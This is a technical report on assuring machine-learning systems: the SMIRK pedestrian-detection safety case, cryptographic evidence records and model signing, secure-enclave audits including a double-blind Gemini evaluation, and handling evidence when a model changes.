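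The team divided the data by pedestrian figure, which is much stricter than dividing the images at random. It trained the model on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and used another man and woman for internal tests. It held back a businesswoman, the boy and a male construction worker for verification.

### Which requirements SMIRK met

Engineers from Infotiv, a company that had no part in developing the model, led the verification. These are the results for the four requirements on recognition:

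| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | With out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also met the other two numerical requirements. The largest position error was 12.8 cm against a limit of 50 cm, and in the system tests the slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process against a limit of 100.

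The model alone produced twice the permitted number of false positives. The developers had set its confidence threshold to give 0.1% false positives on the development data, exactly the limit, which left no margin for new data. Within 80 metres it produced 330 false positives. Borg and colleagues attribute them about equally to pyramids and the boy, but their breakdown lists only 5 for the boy at that distance, so about 300 must have been shapes. The out-of-distribution check rejected every shape and reduced the total to 23.

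The check compresses the part of the image that supposedly shows a pedestrian and then reconstructs it. A large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the training data contained nothing similar. The check runs only after the model has reported a pedestrian, so it can cancel detections but not add them. It raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972.

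Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. For the five-image sequences, this depends on which limit applies. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the tests allow 3%. Borg and colleagues don't explain the difference, and one of the figures may be a mistake. By the written limits, SMIRK fails the false-positive requirement without the check and the sequence requirement with it, because 2.3% of sequences have two or more misses.

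### The construction worker

Borg and colleagues also report results for eight subgroups, including men, women, children, runners and people only partly in view. They identify children as the hardest group and show that SMIRK still meets the limits for them. It recognised the boy in 99.4% of images within 80 metres and missed him in 0.8% of those within 50 metres. Most of the errors with the boy occurred when he was farther away, outside the operating domain.

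SMIRK did much worse with the construction worker. He is the only man in the verification data, so the results for "men" cover only this figure. The check raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed him from 54 to 2,600, while the number for the woman rose only from 74 to 87. Almost all of the worker's misses were within 50 metres. Since the three figures went through the same scenarios, each should appear in about 29,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in roughly 9% of them, above the 7% limit. Nobody in the training data wore work clothes, which may be why the check rejected him.

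This result casts doubt on whether the system meets the requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, though it doesn't breach the 7% limit, which the team applied to all pedestrians together. The check had added only about 20 misses in the internal tests, so the problem appeared only with pedestrian figures that the developers had held back. Borg and colleagues publish the worker's results but don't comment on them.

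Such mistakes could be made worse by a design rule that once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly whatever later images show. One wrong rejection could prevent SMIRK from braking for that person at all.

SMIRK also had trouble with people at the edge of the image. With the check, it missed them in 22% of such images, although there were only about 1,000. The team expected this because object detectors are known to struggle with partly hidden pedestrians.

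### Testing the whole system

Mistakes on single images matter only if they change what the car does. To test whether they do, the team listed starting points, distances, speeds, angles and pedestrian figures, which gave 2,430 possible combinations. It reduced these to 25 drives by pairwise testing, a standard technique in which each pair of values, such as a fast car and a child, should occur together at least once. Another 13 drives used shapes instead of pedestrians. The team then repeated all 38 drives with random changes of up to 10% in the numbers.

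SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 original drives with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker, it braked at the first opportunity. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian ran toward the car from 20 metres away, and the speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. The paper doesn't explain why the speed fell so little, although hard braking over that distance should remove much of it.

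Both drives pass because the requirement is only to start braking when a collision is imminent, not to avoid it. This is partly reasonable, since no system can avoid every collision, but a limit on impact speed would have been closer to what matters to the pedestrian.

### The argument on paper

The appendix to the paper completes the six AMLAS patterns. The main claim is that the recognition component satisfies its safety requirements in the operating domain. For missed pedestrians, the argument runs down from there in four steps:

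1. The model recognises pedestrians as required.
2. It therefore has to meet the numerical and robustness requirements.
3. It meets them on the verification data.
4. The verification results are the evidence.

The side claims are that the verification was independent, the data were sufficient, and the test platform represents the one on which the system will operate. The last claim is true almost by definition, since SMIRK operates only in the simulator where the team tested it. For a real car, it would probably be one of the hardest to support.

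For ghost braking, the diagram lists the out-of-distribution check itself as evidence that the component rejects unfamiliar input, but the existence of a check doesn't show that it works. The test results provide some evidence that it does, though they are in another branch. The summary of the verification argument also omits the verification results from its list of artifacts, although the diagram includes them. These are small slips in a peer-reviewed safety case for a very simple system, and they would be harder to spot in a larger one.

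The argument also depends on having an attentive driver. When the check rejects an image, SMIRK doesn't brake and leaves the decision to the driver. This reduces ghost braking but means SMIRK misses more pedestrians. That is defensible for a driver-assistance system, because an attentive driver can brake for a pedestrian but can't undo a sudden stop. The argument would fail for a driverless car, which has no driver to brake when the system doesn't.

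### Three lessons from the project

Borg and colleagues stress that simulated data are especially weak on negative examples, the things that a model must learn not to mistake for a pedestrian. Nothing appears on a simulated road unless a script puts it there. Only about 2% of the development images contained no pedestrian, and those showed either an empty road or a cylinder. The cylinders were essential for teaching the model to distinguish people from shapes. The false-positive rate of 0.015% does not measure how often the model would mistake the dogs, bins, signs and blowing plastic bags on a real road for pedestrians. Borg and colleagues leave open how to write requirements for negative examples in simulated data.

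They also found object detection surprisingly hard to evaluate, and recommend training the whole project team in what the measures mean. The model draws a box around each pedestrian, and the evaluation divides the area this box shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. A result of 0.5 or more counts as a correct detection. If the model finds a pedestrian but draws the box too small, the result may be 0.3, which counts as a false positive even though the car would be right to brake.

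The 96.1% in the results is the number of correct detections divided by the number of all images within 80 metres. Almost 5,900 of those images contain no pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. The model detected the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contain one, or 98.0% with the check. SMIRK's margin over the 93% limit is therefore larger than 3.1 percentage points.

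The third lesson is about the score developers use to choose among versions of a model. SMIRK uses the object detector YOLOv5, whose standard score gives 90% of the weight to an average over ten levels of overlap between predicted and actual boxes, from 0.5 to 0.95. This favours models that draw tight boxes. The SMIRK team used only the 0.5 level because it was easier to explain in a safety case. This is probably the better choice for emergency braking, since finding pedestrians matters more than outlining them neatly. But neither score distinguishes a model that misses everyone equally often from one that misses mostly children. A team could add fairness to the score, but this would make it harder to interpret, and Borg and colleagues advise teams to agree on such trade-offs openly.

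### How far the evidence reaches

The safety case supports a claim only about a simulated road, and even for that claim the evidence is limited. The 208,884 images come from fewer than 1,900 scenarios and include only three people, so a confidence bound that treated every image as independent would be far too optimistic. SMIRK's results for the next unfamiliar figure could resemble those for the businesswoman or those for the construction worker.

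The simulator may also have made the task easier. The team gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape a simple spherical one. It acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. Members of the team had earlier run very similar scenarios in two simulators and found that the results could differ considerably.

RISE warns on the project's software page against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the learned component, and RISE assumes that the rest of the development complies with the main safety standard for road vehicles. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* therefore overstates the evidence when it calls the argument and its artifacts "proof" that the component has achieved its safety goals.

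SMIRK is more convincing as a demonstration of method. A team outside York completed every stage of AMLAS, although York's researchers ran a workshop for the team. Because the team published the details, readers can find the two limits for five-image sequences and the problem with the construction worker, which they could not have found in a report that said only "all requirements met".

Even this project was not fully open. AI Sweden, a national AI centre, hosts the images but offers them only to its partners. The companies were highly reluctant to sign anything that might suggest liability, so the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. Since the companies were this reluctant about a system that will never leave a simulator, it may be difficult to get named people to take responsibility for the judgements in a real system's safety case.

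### AMLAS since SMIRK

The 2025 version of York's method, by Paterson and colleagues, has 36 artifacts instead of 34, and most of the changes are in the deployment stage. Developers now record their assumptions about the hardware, software and conditions of use, and check that the real platform matches them. For example, a car's computer may need a compressed copy of the model that stores its weights less precisely. The team would then have to repeat the verification tests on that computer.

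The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* has a 2022 prototype tool that builds the safety case as a team works through the stages. According to Paterson and colleagues, AMLAS has supported guidance for defence, the English health service and the car industry.

They describe three other published applications:

- **Sepsis treatment:** Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment, which was difficult because the condition is so uncertain.
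- **Wildfire alerts:** A team from York and industry wrote a complete argument for a satellite-based detector. Its two main hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, closely resemble SMIRK's.
- **Prostate cancer diagnosis:** Jia and colleagues studied a system that is already in clinical use. Deployment revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified, in which the system correctly detects cancer but marks too little of the affected tissue. The team had to return to the hazard analysis.

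Each of these three applications had at least one of AMLAS's developers among its authors, so SMIRK is the only independent one of the four.

AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Its example is a delivery vehicle that learns to navigate to a goal. The AMLAS stages begin to overlap in this case, because the reward developers choose during training also affects which situations the vehicle explores, and therefore what data it learns from. The researchers plan to repeat the work with a physical robot that trains in simulation before operating in the real world.

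Paterson and colleagues list several questions that AMLAS still doesn't answer, including two that came up with SMIRK: how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements in terms of safety.

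## Proving which model, data and code produced a result

Readers of the SMIRK safety case can check its arithmetic, but most can't rerun its tests, because AI Sweden offers the images only to its partners. They have to trust that the published counts came from the published model. The pipeline company will face the same problem when it shows its results to a safety regulator. Its retrained model missed 9 of 1,000 cracked welds, and the regulator may ask whether that figure came from the model on the crews' laptops, the agreed test images and an unedited test script.

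### What goes into an evidence record

An evidence record for R1 might look like this, with shortened hashes:

```
requirement:     R1, missed cracks
pass condition:  at most 10 misses in 1,000 cracked welds
model:           weights file, hash 7c1e...
settings:        cut-off 0.31
test data:       1,000 X-rays with labels, hash e09b...
test code:       script and library versions, hash 52d4...
raw output:      one score per image, hash b8f0...
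result:          9 misses in 1,000, pass
attempt:         second (the first model missed 15 in 1,000 and failed)
run by, date:    ...
```

The cut-off, which is easy to forget, isn't part of the weights, so the same model file with a higher cut-off would flag fewer welds and miss more cracks. The regulator can use the raw output to recount the misses and sort them by site or pipe diameter.

A similar list appears in *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a framework for proving facts about how a language model was trained, tested or used. For a test, it hashes the model, the tokenizer (which turns text into numbers), the test data, the score and the software that runs the test. It can also add a signed report from the graphics processor (GPU). These records are enough to identify one run, but they include no requirement, pass condition or count of earlier attempts, so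 a company would have to add those.

Some systems change the input before the model receives it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record for funding agencies that use a language model to help score applications. The record contains one hash of the application as submitted and another of the cleaned-up text that went into the model, so an appeals board can check whether anyone altered the application before it reached the model. If the weld software crops or brightens its X-rays, the company needs both hashes too.

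### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Two different files could both be recorded in MLTE as "weld model 2.1". If the record includes a hash, the regulator can compare it with the hash of the file on a crew's laptop.

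Models often consist of many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the usual solution, a manifest that lists the path and hash of every file.

Hashes also let the company commit to a set of test images without publishing them. The hash hides the contents only if nobody can guess them. It would not hide the number of misses in 1,000 welds, for example, because anyone could hash all 1,001 possible values and see which one matches.

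Very large data sets are harder, because they don't fit in memory. Training software reads records from disk in random order, and someone could alter a record after the software has hashed the file but before it reads that record. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record at the moment of use and multiply the results together:

```
H = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × ... × h(record n, n)   (mod q)
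```

Here h turns a record and its position into a large number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so the software can read the records in any order and get the same H. H still reveals whether someone has swapped two records, because h includes each record's position.

A hash in a text file proves little if the data scientist can edit the file. If the head of inspection digitally signs the record with a private key, anyone with the matching public key can check that the record hasn't changed since. The signature also shows who vouched for the record, unless someone else used the key, but it doesn't show that the record is true.

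A public append-only log adds a date to each record. Anyone can read the log, and the company can't edit or remove old entries without others noticing. If the company logs R1's pass condition and the hashes of the model and test images before the test, it can't later pretend that the limit had always been 3%. MLTE's own records can't rule this out. The log entry has to be readable, because a company that logs only hashes could log those of ten plans with different limits and later reveal only the plan whose limit its model met.

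### Formats for signed records

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents a model-signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. OpenSSF says its tools can sign models of any format or size and accept several kinds of signing key.

NVIDIA, an early user, has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. Both catalogues are large, but they belong to companies whose engineers helped to launch the standard, so these examples are little evidence of how widely others will adopt it.

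As OpenSSF points out, nothing on a public model hub indicates whether an uploaded model is the one its developers meant to produce. Signing at upload is convenient, but it shows only that the file hasn't changed since the upload. Developers who sign at the end of training can also detect a swap between training and upload.

A signature on the weights doesn't record how the developers made them or how well they work. Other formats can record this, and many of them use in-toto, a general format for signed statements. An in-toto statement identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it. In the GitHub proposal *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean notes that the model signature, a record of how the model was built, and a list of its components and training data can all take this form. A reader could then check them all with the same tools.

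The usual format for the build record is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its first level requires a record of the build. The second requires the service that ran the build to sign the record, and the third requires that service to keep its signing key out of the developers' reach. SLSA was designed for ordinary software, which an outsider can often rebuild from the source code to get an identical file. Repeating a training run usually gives slightly different weights, so a false training record is harder to expose. The OMS tools don't yet support signed build records, but *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, lists them among the plans for future releases.

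In-toto also has a type of statement for test results. Its main field allows only pass, warning or fail, so the weld team would have to put the 9 misses and the limit of 10 in a linked file.

CycloneDX, a format for listing a product's components, comes closest to an assurance case. Since version 1.6, released in 2024, a CycloneDX file can also contain requirements, claims and evidence, and link them to each other. In the weld project, R1 would be a requirement, "the model misses at most 2% of cracked welds in the field" would be a claim, and the record above would be the evidence. The team could put its doubts about the labels in the field for counter-evidence. A program can then list every requirement that has no claim and every claim that has no evidence. It can't check whether the evidence supports the claim. The format also has a field for a confidence score, but the score is a person's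 guess.

### Secure enclaves

All these records depend on an honest signer. If the company signs a record with 9 misses when there were 19, every hash and signature will still be valid. The simplest remedy is to give the regulator the model and the images so that it can rerun the test. This should work well for the weld model, which always gives the same answer for the same image.

Proving which model, data and code produced a result is harder when neither the developer nor the evaluator wants to share files. The developer may have spent a lot of money on the model and fear that someone will steal it. An evaluator who sends secret test questions to the developer risks having them end up in the next model's training data. A secure enclave is an isolated, encrypted computing environment that can prove what code it runs. Both sides can load their files into it without being able to read each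 other's.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how the proof works:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it.
3. The chip signs a report containing these hashes, a random number that the outsider has just sent, and a new public key created inside the enclave.
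4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software that should be running.
5. If everything matches, the outsider encrypts the data with the enclave's public key and sends it.

The random number prevents someone from passing off an old report as a new one. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the company that owns the computer can't read what is inside.

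Step 4 is useful only if the outsider knows which software the hashes identify. Ideally the source code is public and anyone who builds it gets exactly the same files. Otherwise the outsider learns that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.

The signed report is an attestation in the narrow, cryptographic sense, and it shows only which software ran. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses the word more broadly, for technical assurances about properties such as a model's performance or fairness, and lists AI governance platforms next to secure chips. A buyer could easily mistake the chip's report for evidence that the model is fair.

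### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to connect a test result to the model that people later use. Its three-step protocol involves a model provider, an auditor, and users who want to know that they are talking to the audited model.

Some enclaves are too small for a large model, so the provider can first send the encrypted model to an enclave that compresses it by storing each weight less precisely. The enclave hashes both versions, returns the compressed one to the provider in encrypted form, and publishes a signed statement that it came from the original.

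Before the audit, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and data. A new enclave starts and proves what software it is running. The provider then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents either side's code from interfering with the enclave, and outputs a single overall result. It signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data, and the statement goes into a public log.

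**Users can verify the model.** Another enclave fetches the audit statements from the log. The provider loads the model, and the enclave stops if the model's hash doesn't match the audit statements. The user checks the enclave's report and sends an encrypted question. The answer comes with a signed statement linking the question, the answer, the model and the audit result. If the answer is harmful, the user can take this statement to the regulator as proof that an audited model produced it.

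The last step is the protocol's main advantage over an ordinary signed test report, which can't show that the provider is still running the same model. It also guards against mistakes such as deploying the wrong version. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use it in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

### What the prototype cost

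Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Their enclave could use only ordinary processors, so they compared it with the same kind of processor without an enclave and with a GPU. Prices are per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words):

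| Set-up | Price | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| 4 cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| 8 cores, no enclave, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

According to the paper's introduction, the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first figure is right, but the second compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and was about 110 times slower, so a test that takes 8 minutes on the GPU would take about 15 hours in the enclave.

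Most of this overhead has little to do with encryption. The enclave ran only about 10% slower than the same four cores without it. It cost twice as much because it needed a larger machine, part of which had to be reserved for the host system. The rest of the gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that running on GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

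The three processor set-ups used the same compressed model, but their accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points because the model picks its words partly at random. The GPU's 7.5-point lead over the enclave is probably too large to be chance. Compression is a likely cause, and faster hardware alone won't fix it. Some of the lead may also come from the GPU version's ability to take in more text at once.

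Schnabl and colleagues propose that a provider could audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, linking the two with the signed statement from the first step. That statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that the two models behave alike. In this experiment they apparently didn't, as the compressed model did worse on the exam. A lower score may make an audit more cautious in some tests, but in a test of dangerous skills, a less capable model could look safer than the one deployed. The provider should deploy the version it audited, or test both.

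The signed result also needs the same statistical treatment as any other. In the enclave, the model gave toxic answers in 12 of 500 cases (2.4%). The log doesn't include the 95% upper confidence bound, which is about 3.9%, so a reader would have to calculate it.

### Attestation with a GPU

By 2026, Chantasantitam and colleagues had a working prototype on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU with enclave support. They ran it with three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters (weights) and measured how much time the hashing and signing added. These are some of their times for Llama-3.1-8B, except for the last row, which involves no model:

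| Task | Without attestation | With attestation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU test, data in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 3% |
| MMLU test, data read from disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 13% |
| Further training, data read from disk | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Chat with 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Single prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Statistics on a large text collection, read from disk | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |

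Hashing the 15 GB model takes almost half a minute, whatever the task. This triples the time for one prompt but hardly matters when the software can spread it over a long test. Data on disk adds about 2.4 milliseconds per record, which is a lot only if the task does little with each record.

The paper reports an overhead below 11% for common operations, but its tables show slightly more for the MMLU test and the chat. The tables also divide the extra time by the total time with attestation, which makes the increase look smaller. The single prompt takes three times as long with attestation, but its overhead is given as 66%. The main result still holds, which is that attesting a typical test on a GPU adds minutes at most. The comparison leaves out the overhead of the enclave itself, because the runs without attestation also took place inside one. Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, put that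 overhead at less than 5%.

The framework can also attest to earlier steps, such as data cleaning, training and compression. A company could chain these attestations together to show that the model that got a particular score was trained on a particular data set. An ordinary build record can't provide this evidence about training.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

These prototypes used public models and public test questions, so nobody had secrets to protect. The same was true in 2024, when Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows of a public data set. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which both sides had real secrets to protect.

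The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran one of two separate evaluations, using unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the two sides.

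The two sides can keep their data secret from each other more easily than they can agree on code. Each side has to approve the program that will handle its secrets, but Google's code for running the model is also secret, and an evaluator's scoring method may be too. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code. The enclave then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying numbers, none of which can send data out. An evaluator could therefore be fairly sure, without reading the hidden code, that it doesn't copy the prompts.

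The pilot didn't manage this. Gemini depends on Google's own software, and rewriting it to use only public functions would have been too much work. Some of the code therefore went unchecked, which AVERI knew when it accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, because the build requires Google's private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's report.

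The last point matters especially in this pilot because Google owned both the computer and the model being tested. An enclave protects its users from the computer's owner as long as the owner and the chip's manufacturer don't conspire. The evaluators had much better protection than Google's ordinary service would have given them, but they still had to trust Google at several points. Trask and colleagues disclose all of these gaps and plan to work on them. An obvious improvement would be to run the next test on another company's cloud, if Google would allow its weights there.

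Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the evaluators' findings, but the report contains no scores, so the pilot provides no evidence about whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe. The report does show that the procedure works and that the lawyers and security staff of several organisations were willing to approve it. Getting that approval may have been the harder part. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

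The pilot also doesn't show that the method works for the largest models, because it ran on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, and current enclaves are generally not practical at that scale.

### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip, because it proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result and anyone can check it without seeing the secret inputs. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a given hash scored 51.4% on a given test, while keeping the weights private. However, producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which a single training step took about 15 minutes to prove for VGG11, an image classifier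 that is tiny by current standards. Bicakci considers such proofs still too computationally demanding for language models with tens of billions of parameters. The AViD summary, however, reports that the proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, but that researchers have been closing the gap for two years and real-time proofs for frontier models are becoming plausible "in coming years". It gives no current figure for the overhead, and for now a test in an enclave takes far less computation.

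A trusted party can also rerun a sample of the test and compare the outputs. This needs no special hardware or mathematics, but that party must be allowed to see the model. A language model can also give different outputs for the same input, even with random word choice turned off, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. Researchers at the workshop presented a prototype that handles these differences.

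### How a genuine record can mislead

Enclaves shift trust to the hardware maker. If the maker's signing keys leak, anyone who has them can forge reports. Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude these attacks from what their framework protects against, and RAND is too optimistic in repeating a description of enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access", which comes from a company that stores digital assets. According to the AViD summary, enclaves usually offer limited protection from sophisticated physical attacks, and reports from trusted chips would probably not be enough on their own if a hostile government controlled the data centre.

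Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that readers can choose which maker to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also increases the risk of leaking the model and the test, because an attacker needs to compromise only one chip to get them.

Mistakes in the surrounding software are probably more common than broken chips. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes a review by the security company Trail of Bits of an enclave system that Meta built to run AI features on private messages. The review found 28 issues, eight of them serious. In some cases, the signed report didn't cover everything that could affect the system's behaviour, so the report could look correct while the system was compromised. Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 issues fully and four partly, and chose to leave eight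 minor ones. Trail of Bits thinks other enclave systems are likely to have similar flaws. People who relied on Meta's enclave couldn't have found these problems by checking its signature, so evaluators will need similar reviews of their own enclaves.

A developer can report results selectively without exploiting a technical flaw. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. All 27 scores could have had valid attestations. If the weld team tested ten models whose true miss rates were each slightly above the 2% limit, and passed any model with at most 10 misses in 1,000, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one pass. The company could then show the regulator a genuine record of that pass and leave out the other tests.

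A log can prevent this if every test has to be entered before it starts. The regulator could then see any planned test without a result and ask what happened. Only the auditor should have the test data, so that the company can't practise on it elsewhere.

A genuine result can still come from a poor test. Bicakci writes that remote attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". An enclave could have confirmed SMIRK's very low false-positive rate without revealing that the simulated test road had no dogs or plastic bags on it.

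Secrecy can make a poor test harder to notice. Attestable Audits releases one overall result, partly to protect the test data. SMIRK passed overall, and its trouble with the construction worker showed up only in the separate counts for each pedestrian. To catch such a problem inside an enclave, an auditor has to anticipate it and write the test to report each group separately.

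## Keeping evidence valid when the model changes

An evidence record belongs to one exact version of a model. Suppose the pipeline company has approved the retrained weld model, which missed 9 of 1,000 cracks. A year later, the programmer wants to compress it by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, so that it drains the crews' laptop batteries more slowly. The compressed file has a new hash, and nobody has tested that exact version. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, holds that evidence for one configuration "cannot be presumed valid after a material change". The company has to decide which changes are material and what evidence each one affects.

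### What makes evidence stale

| Change | What may survive | What the team has to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Requirements, labels, the analysis of harm | Every test of the model, and the check that no test image has slipped into the training data |
| Fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) | The same, plus the history of the original model | Every test, including tests of abilities that the fine-tuning wasn't meant to touch |
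| Compression | Evidence about the training and test data | Accuracy, speed and memory |
| New prompt or tool for a language model | Tests of the model that use neither | Tests of the whole system, and of what the model can do with the tool |
| New sensor | Limits and their justification | Tests on images from the new sensor |
| Shift in the operating domain | Results for conditions that still occur | Tests for new conditions, and the weight given to each old one |
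| Changed requirement | Raw outputs | Pass or fail decisions, and the reason for the new limit |
| Worn-out test set | Its use for finding new faults | Any claim about the miss rate |

Only retraining, fine-tuning and compression change the weights. A team that watches nothing but the model's hash will overlook the other five.

Changes that look minor can have large effects. Compression probably explains much of Llama-3.1-8B's lower exam score in the enclave experiment, and a language model with unchanged weights gave harmful answers at a higher temperature but none at a lower one. Adding the out-of-distribution check made SMIRK miss pedestrians in about 14 times as many images, although its detection model stayed the same. These cases don't show how much a typical update changes, but they do show that the tests are worth repeating even when only a setting has changed.

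A changed requirement is the easiest case to handle, provided the team has kept the raw output. If the company tightened R1 from 2% to 1.5%, it could check the old scores against the new limit in seconds. The approved model would fail, because 9 misses in 1,000 give an upper bound of about 1.6% on the miss rate.

### Tracing the effects of a change

Change impact analysis is a procedure for finding which parts of an assurance case a change has affected. It needs links from each claim to the evidence records and judgements behind it, and from each of those to its inputs, such as weights, settings, images, labels and test code. With the links in place, the procedure is short:

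```
changed = every input that differs from the approved version

mark each record or judgement that uses a changed input
mark each claim that rests on a marked item,
     and repeat until no new claim gets a mark

for each marked item, from the bottom of the argument up:
    rerun the test,
    or re-argue the judgement,
    or accept the old evidence and write down why
    remove the mark if the item still holds

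release the new version only when no marks remain
```

For the compressed weld model, it gives the following results:

| Part of the argument | Affected? | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 2: a 2% limit is safe enough | No | Keeps the analysis |
| Goal 5: the test result for R1 | Yes | Reruns the test |
| Assumption: misses are independent | Yes | Counts the misses at each site again |
| Goal 6: test welds resemble field welds | Not by compression, but a year has passed | Compares the test set with this year's inspection logs |
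| Goal 7: the labels are correct | No | Labels any new images by the same method |
| Goal 8: inspectors find the cracks that the model flags | Possibly | Checks that false alarms haven't become more common, since these could make inspectors careless |
| R2 and R3 | Yes | Reruns both, with R3 on a field laptop |

Goals 1, 3 and 4 are also marked because they depend on Goal 5. The team can rerun its stored test cases for R1 to R3 to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. MLTE's documentation lists this kind of regression testing as a benefit of keeping the test code, data and results.

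The procedure can follow only the links that somebody has recorded. If the team had left Goal 8 out of its argument, a rise in false alarms would not prompt anyone to ask about the inspectors. The procedure also saves less work than it does for conventional software, where an engineer can often show that a change to one module can't affect another. Any change to a network's weights could change its output for any image, so the procedure marks almost every test of the model. The savings come from not having to redo the labels, the limits and the analysis of harm, which took people much longer to produce than the test took to run.

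### The welds behind the totals

The team has collected another 1,000 cracked welds since the approval, and runs both versions on them. The approved version misses 12 and the compressed version misses 14. Two extra misses in 1,000 might seem too few to worry about, but the totals leave out most of what happened:

| | Compressed version finds the crack | Compressed version misses it |
|---|---|---|
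| Approved version finds the crack | 979 | 9 |
| Approved version misses it | 7 | 5 |

Compression changed the outcome for 16 welds. The new version misses 14 cracks, including 9 that the old one caught, but it also catches 7 that the old one missed. Those 7 offset most of the losses in the overall miss rate. Suppose that all 9 losses are among 100 cracked welds from the widest pipes, and that the 7 gains are elsewhere. The miss rate for the widest pipes has then risen by 9 percentage points, while the overall rate has risen by 0.2 points. Somebody should look at the images of those 9 welds before doing any statistics.

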